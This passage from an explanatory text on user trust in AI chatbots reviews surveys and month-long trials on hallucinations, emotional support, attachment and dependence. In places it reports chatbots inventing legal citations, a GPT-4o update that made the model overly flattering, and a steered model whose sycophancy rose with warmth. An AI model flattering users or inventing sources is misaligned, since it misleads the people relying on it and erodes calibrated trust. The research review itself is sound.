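A chatbot's errors seldom lead to an official investigation, so researchers have to ask users about them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked mostly open questions about ChatGPT and hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. Five participants had never used a chatbot, and the researchers asked them only why.

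Of the other 187, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it hadn't changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot.

The 49% probably includes very different people. Some had nothing to react to, since 18% of users said they had never encountered a hallucination and another 14% weren't sure. This group may be overtrusting. Others had expected errors from the start, so a new one gave them no reason to change their minds, and their trust may be well calibrated. A third group may have noticed errors but excused them because they liked the chatbot, which would be an effect of affective trust. The survey can't show how many people were in each group.

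Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations led people to calibrate their trust to the situation. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70% to 80% when the information had to be correct. But the stakes don't change how likely an answer is to be correct. This participant seems to be describing a sensible rule for reliance, which is to check more when more is at stake. To show that people's trust was calibrated, the researchers would have needed to compare it with how often ChatGPT answered their questions correctly, which they did not measure.

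Most participants said they checked ChatGPT's output, 38% always and 51% selectively. One participant described checking more when an error would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical. The first two are good reasons to check, but checking for the third reason catches only errors that look wrong. More than half of those who had come across hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. They would have missed the well-written ones, so they may think hallucinations are rarer and easier to spot than they are.

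People may not describe their own checking accurately either. Some participants said they always verified ChatGPT's output but also said they relied uncritically on its summaries.

Two participants appear to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw the researchers' example of a hallucination. One had often used ChatGPT to summarise texts and now wondered whether to stop using it altogether. The survey is therefore a flawed record of everyday experience, because it changed the trust it was meant to measure. The two reactions also suggest that a single example from someone else can change a person's trust more than many uses in which they noticed nothing wrong.

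About 9% of participants expressed emotions such as annoyance or concern in reaction to errors. These emotions differ from liking a chatbot for its manner because they carry information about its accuracy. Someone who is annoyed by a false answer and checks the next one is using that information.

### Invented citations

A chatbot can also invent references for its answers. In experiments that Ryser and colleagues review, even invented references tended to raise users' trust until the users checked them. One participant in the survey didn't verify answers, assuming that ChatGPT took its information from valid Google sources. This participant's trust was based on an understanding of how the system works, but that understanding was wrong.

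Some lawyers have submitted court filings that cite cases invented by a chatbot. Such a filing is very good evidence that nobody looked up the case, but it doesn't show why. One lawyer may overtrust the chatbot because they think it searches a database of real judgments. Another may suspect that the citation is wrong but run out of time to check it. Both have misused the chatbot, but explaining how chatbots work would help only the first. Court records also leave out the lawyers who found the invented case and removed it before filing.

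### When an update changes the system

People learn about a particular version of a system, which its developer may then replace with another that has the same name and appearance. Their experience with the old version is weaker evidence about the new one. This problem of temporal specificity can arise even when the new version is better.

Take the bookkeeper's friendly assistant again, which gets 64 of 80 domestic questions right but only 6 of 20 import questions. Because she knows it is weak on imports and checks all of those answers, her final work is right in 84 cases out of 100. An update then improves the import answers but makes the domestic ones slightly worse:

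| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right on domestic sales (of 80) | 64 | 56 |
| Right on imports (of 20) | 6 | 18 |
| Assistant's total | 70 | 74 |
| Total after she checks all the imports | 84 | 76 |

The assistant is more accurate than before, but her work is worse because she is checking the wrong answers. The company could truthfully announce this improvement, and the announcement would probably make her check less.

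She could protect herself by keeping ten questions of each kind, with known answers, and asking them again after every update. She could expect the score on imports to rise from 3 to 9, which she would notice, and the score on domestic sales to fall from 8 to 7, which could easily be chance. She would need well over a hundred domestic questions to have a good chance of detecting that decline, so she would tend to miss it unless the company told her.

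Something similar may have happened on the *Royal Majesty*. Four months before the grounding, the shipping company moved the GPS antenna to reduce the dropouts that made the map jump. The crew complained much less afterwards. But the antenna's cable ran through an area where people sometimes walked and could trip on it. The NTSB couldn't determine whether that was how it came loose. Either way, moving the antenna removed many of the small, obvious failures that reminded the officers the GPS could be wrong, without protecting them from a silent one.

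Software updates also make it harder for drivers to judge how much to rely on a system. According to the Associated Press, Tesla told regulators that three of the nine poor-visibility crashes would not have happened with newer software. If Tesla is right, drivers of apparently identical cars needed different levels of caution in the same fog, depending on their software version.

An update can also change users' affective trust by changing a chatbot's manner, even if its accuracy stays the same. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made it overly flattering. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, some users reported grief and anger. Such a sense of loss would count as a sign of affective trust on McAllister's questionnaire.

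These reactions are good evidence that some users were attached to the model, but weaker evidence that they trusted what it told them, since people can miss a chatbot's company while doubting its answers. The users who complained in public may also have differed from the many who didn't. Still, attached users could have experienced even a more accurate replacement as a loss, and may have been slow to rely on it where it would have served them better.

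## Surveys and long-run studies of AI users

Population surveys can estimate how many people hold an attitude, and trials that follow people for weeks can track how it changes. Public complaints about losing GPT-4o can't establish how common the feelings behind them were, or how those feelings developed.

### Using AI without trusting it

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest surveys on the subject, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). The global figures below come from The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, and the Australian ones from *The Australian Story* (2025) and HCAMag's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing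 use*.

| What people said | All countries | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| They use AI regularly | 66% | 50% |
| They expect AI to bring a range of benefits | 83% | 65% |
| They are willing to trust AI | 46% | 36% |

In this survey, five people in six expect AI to do some good, but most are unwilling to trust it. The question about benefits is mainly about what AI can do. People respond more negatively to questions about safety. In Australia, 78% were concerned about negative outcomes, so at least 43% both expected benefits and worried about harm. Worldwide, only 43% thought current regulation was adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. Willingness to trust involves both accepting the risk and expecting the benefit, so someone who thinks AI is highly capable may still be unwilling to trust it. This is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be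 vulnerable.

If 66% of people use AI regularly and only 46% are willing to trust it, at least 20% use it without being willing to trust it. They may use a chatbot for things that don't matter much, check what it tells them, or have no better option. People may also be thinking of different systems when they answer the two questions. A bookkeeper might use an AI assistant every day to tidy up her emails, then say she is unwilling to trust "AI" because she is thinking of a bank's software that turns down loans.

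However, low stated trust doesn't seem to stop people from relying on AI carelessly. The New Times also reports that 66% of people, apparently those who use AI at work, rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and that 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, by contrast, 89% said they checked ChatGPT's output always or selectively. Both results could be accurate, since a person who checks selectively also leaves some answers unchecked. But a company could make its users seem much more or less careful by choosing which figure to publish.

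In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues also report that about half of people don't feel they understand AI, or when and how it is used. Those who trust it anyway must be relying on something else, such as their own experience, other people's opinions or how the system makes them feel. The survey measures the level of trust but not its calibration, because "AI" has no single accuracy rate that would show whether 46% is too low or too high.

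### Who confides in a chatbot?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults about their use of AI before starting a trial. They recruited the sample to match the census on age, gender and race. A third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of the whole sample, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These users mostly used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, not products designed as companions.

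Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Spain, Italy, France, Germany and the Netherlands in November 2025. Of 4,641 valid respondents, 1,343 had used a chatbot for emotional support. The share ranged from 20% in France to 59% in Britain.

The British figure is far above the 33% in Kirk and colleagues' sample, although their question also covered companionship. Use may have grown in the months between the surveys, but the British sample was also unusual, since 45 of its 184 users said they had a PhD, many times the rate in the population. The British survey is therefore more useful for comparing users than for estimating how many there are.

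Amat-Lefort and colleagues had the 1,343 users rate statements about their chatbot from 1 to 5. They then fitted a structural equation model, which works like the path analyses of trust in ChatGPT but infers each attitude from several statements. The coefficients are in standard deviations:

| What users thought of the chatbot | Link with trust | Link with perceived benefits |
|---|---|---|
| It protects their privacy | .486 | .138 |
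| It adapts to them personally | .261 | .312 |
| It seems humanlike | .153 | .263 |
| It is biased | −.111 | −.297 |

Trust and perceived benefits both predicted how often people said they used a chatbot for support, with coefficients of .348 and .476.

The researchers had planned to measure anthropomorphism and two kinds of empathy separately, but the answers formed one factor, so they combined the three as "humanlikeness". This measure includes "The chatbot feels more like a companion than a tool" and other statements about the chatbot's emotional involvement. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how much empathy alone contributes to trust. The same two kinds of empathy had different effects when Kadambi and colleagues varied them in an experiment, so it may still matter which one a developer builds in.

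Privacy appears to matter about three times as much as humanlikeness for trust, but the wording of the questions exaggerates this. One of the four privacy statements is "I trust the chatbot to handle sensitive information safely", and one of the four trust statements is "Overall, I trust the chatbot", so people who agree with the first will tend to agree with the second. Another privacy statement, "I feel safe sharing my emotions with the chatbot", is about as close to affective trust as anything in the survey. The trust statements are mostly about credible information and honesty, which are closer to rational trust. A more cautious reading is that people who feel safe confiding in a chatbot also tend to find it credible.

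All five statements in the bias scale describe a lack of bias, for example that the chatbot avoids biased assumptions about the user's gender. The negative coefficients for bias therefore make sense only if the researchers reversed the scores.

They also say they used half the sample to find the grouping of the statements and the other half to test it. But the reported measure of fit (an RMSEA of .048) matches the full sample of 1,343. For half the sample, or 672, it would be about .068. The test apparently included the answers that had suggested the grouping.

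### Differences between groups of users

Seeming humanlike was most strongly linked to trust in Britain and the United States, with a coefficient of .303. The coefficient was .139 in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and close to zero in Spain and Italy. These coefficients appear to be in points on the rating scale, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Among people aged 45 or over, there was no detectable link. A warm manner may therefore win trust more effectively in some places and age groups than in others.

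Privacy was more strongly linked to trust among women (.516) than among men (.368). But the paper first reports 660 men and 681 women, then 681 men and 660 women in the group analysis. If the labels in that analysis were swapped, the link was stronger among men.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues claim that older and less educated users "bypass" trust and use chatbots for their practical benefits. Trust had almost no link with use among people without a degree (a coefficient of .077, compared with .556 among those with an undergraduate degree). Among people aged 45 or over, the coefficient was .165, which was not significant.

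This would be worrying if true, since people might be confiding in systems they had never really judged. But trust and perceived benefits had an estimated correlation of about .80 in this survey. When two predictors are this closely related, a model can easily attribute nearly all of their shared influence to one of them. That may have happened here, because the coefficient for benefits was unusually large in exactly the groups where the coefficient for trust was small. Everyone in the analysis was also already a user, so it can't show what people needed before they started. People who use a chatbot often may have come to trust it as a result.

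### Attachment and dependence are not trust

The trials that follow people for weeks measure attachment and emotional dependence more thoroughly than they measure trust. Attachment is an emotional bond that shows when someone misses the other party or is sad to part from them. Emotional dependence is a felt need for the other party that makes being without them hard to bear. Unlike either, affective trust includes an expectation of help.

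Trust and dependence often go together, but they don't have to. A patient may trust a doctor for her kindness and never think about her between appointments, while smokers depend on cigarettes without expecting any help from them. Users who missed GPT-4o may still have doubted its answers. McAllister's questionnaire mixes the two by counting a sense of loss as a sign of affective trust. That is reasonable for colleagues who already work together well, but riskier for a product designed to keep people talking.

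### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a trial at MIT and OpenAI in which Americans used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. People who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out, which would make the remaining users look more attached than a typical group.

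Each week, participants rated statements about emotional dependence from 1 to 5. One was "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot", and another described an "unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot became distant. The average rating was 1.45 after the first week, so most people rejected most of these statements.

The chatbot with the engaging voice was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect users' emotions. After adjusting for time spent, its users ended up 0.11 points *less* dependent than people who used text, and those with the neutral voice 0.07 points less, so a more humanlike manner doesn't always create dependence. The advantages of voice faded among heavy users. Text conversations also contained more emotional exchanges and more personal disclosure, so a voice isn't necessarily what makes a chatbot feel close.

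People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial lonelier and more dependent, even when they had started at the same level. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the required five minutes, so those who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

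Fang and colleagues asked about trust only at the end of the month-long study. They cite a scale by Johnson and Grayson that distinguishes cognitive from affective trust in service providers, but report a single result for trust. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it (coefficient 0.13). This result doesn't show whether trust led to dependence or the reverse, which kind of trust was involved, or whether trust had grown over the month.

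Some dependence may have little to do with affection. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that people might come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and lose confidence in making their own.

### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues had more control over the chatbot's manner because they used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. Adding the vector to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, made it warm, personal and likely to claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. By varying the amount, they created five versions on a scale from −1 to +1.

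The 2,028 adults who had answered the survey signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, between April and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, using a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 90% of those who started were still taking part at the end. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again a month later.

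The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, using ratings from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
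| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |

None of these outcomes is trust, so the trial doesn't directly show whether affective trust grew, but some are feelings that affective trust could rest on. Over the weeks, people found the warm versions less engaging and came to like the cold ones more. They also felt less understood by both. On this evidence, the emotional advantage of a friendly chatbot mostly wears off, though it doesn't disappear within a month.

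Willingness to confide may be an exception. People who discussed personal matters were more comfortable sharing their thoughts with the AI than people who discussed politics, and this gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the last. The measure of reliance, which combined acting on the AI's advice with wishing to talk to it between sessions, followed a similar pattern. Both the chatbot's manner and a month of talking about oneself seem to affect these outcomes.

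These feelings were partly independent of people's judgements of competence. People rated the warm versions as more engaging but no more helpful, and the warm versions' appeal declined while their relative helpfulness stayed the same. In personal conversations, though, ratings of both helpfulness and appeal fell relative to those in political conversations, so the two aren't always separate.

Helpfulness ratings also don't measure accuracy. In separate tests, Kirk and colleagues found that the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the setting increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than they used in the trial. If the model was also more sycophantic in the trial conversations, people rated a more flattering adviser as equally helpful. This fits the finding that training models for warmth can make them less reliable in ways that users can't easily notice.

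### Wanting it more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues think the rise in sadness, alongside declining appeal, may be an early sign of dependence. But the rise came mainly in the final week. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and that week the conversations were finished for good. Some of the increase may reflect this change in the statement's meaning rather than a bond that had grown all month.

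To measure behaviour as well as ratings, the researchers let people stay a little longer at the end to say goodbye to the AI. Forty-four per cent did, and they were much sadder about the ending than those who left. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the two studies. But people who used relationship-seeking versions of the AI were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people who used relationship-avoiding ones. This behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than the ratings that warmth creates attachment.

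Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people had grown sadder about separation from the AI while liking it less, and they treat this as a signal of dependency. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about 68% of people grew sadder and 41% came to like the AI less, so 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated.

The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

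Relationship-seeking versions of the AI slightly improved people's mood after a conversation, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health by the end of the month. The estimate for emotional health is precise enough to rule out all but a very small average effect in this population, though a few vulnerable people could still have been seriously harmed.

In the survey of emotional support, users who thought their chatbot adapted to them personally tended to trust it more. In the trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some people a model with a memory. Those people clearly noticed, but it made little difference to how much they liked the AI. Even among people whose model had no memory, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. A user who already likes a chatbot may therefore think it knows her, and in a survey this would look like evidence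 that personalisation builds trust.

### When the models change

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT within months of Fang and colleagues' paper, and the Llama model that Kirk and colleagues used was much smaller than the leading systems of the time. Newer models may be more accurate, and they also seek relationships more. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.3 on the study's own scale. Liking and attachment were highest at +0.5 and lower at +1, so developers were moving towards the level of warmth that people liked most.

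Surveys have a similar problem, because people who say they trust "AI" are judging whatever they have used or heard about so far. If a later survey finds more trust, the systems may have improved, or people may have grown used to them. Trust could also become less accurate as it rises. Suppose the bookkeeper's trust in an assistant rises from 70 to 80 out of 100 while its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. Her trust was well calibrated before and is now too low. To detect this, researchers would have to test the assistant each time they measure trust, using the kinds of questions its users ask.
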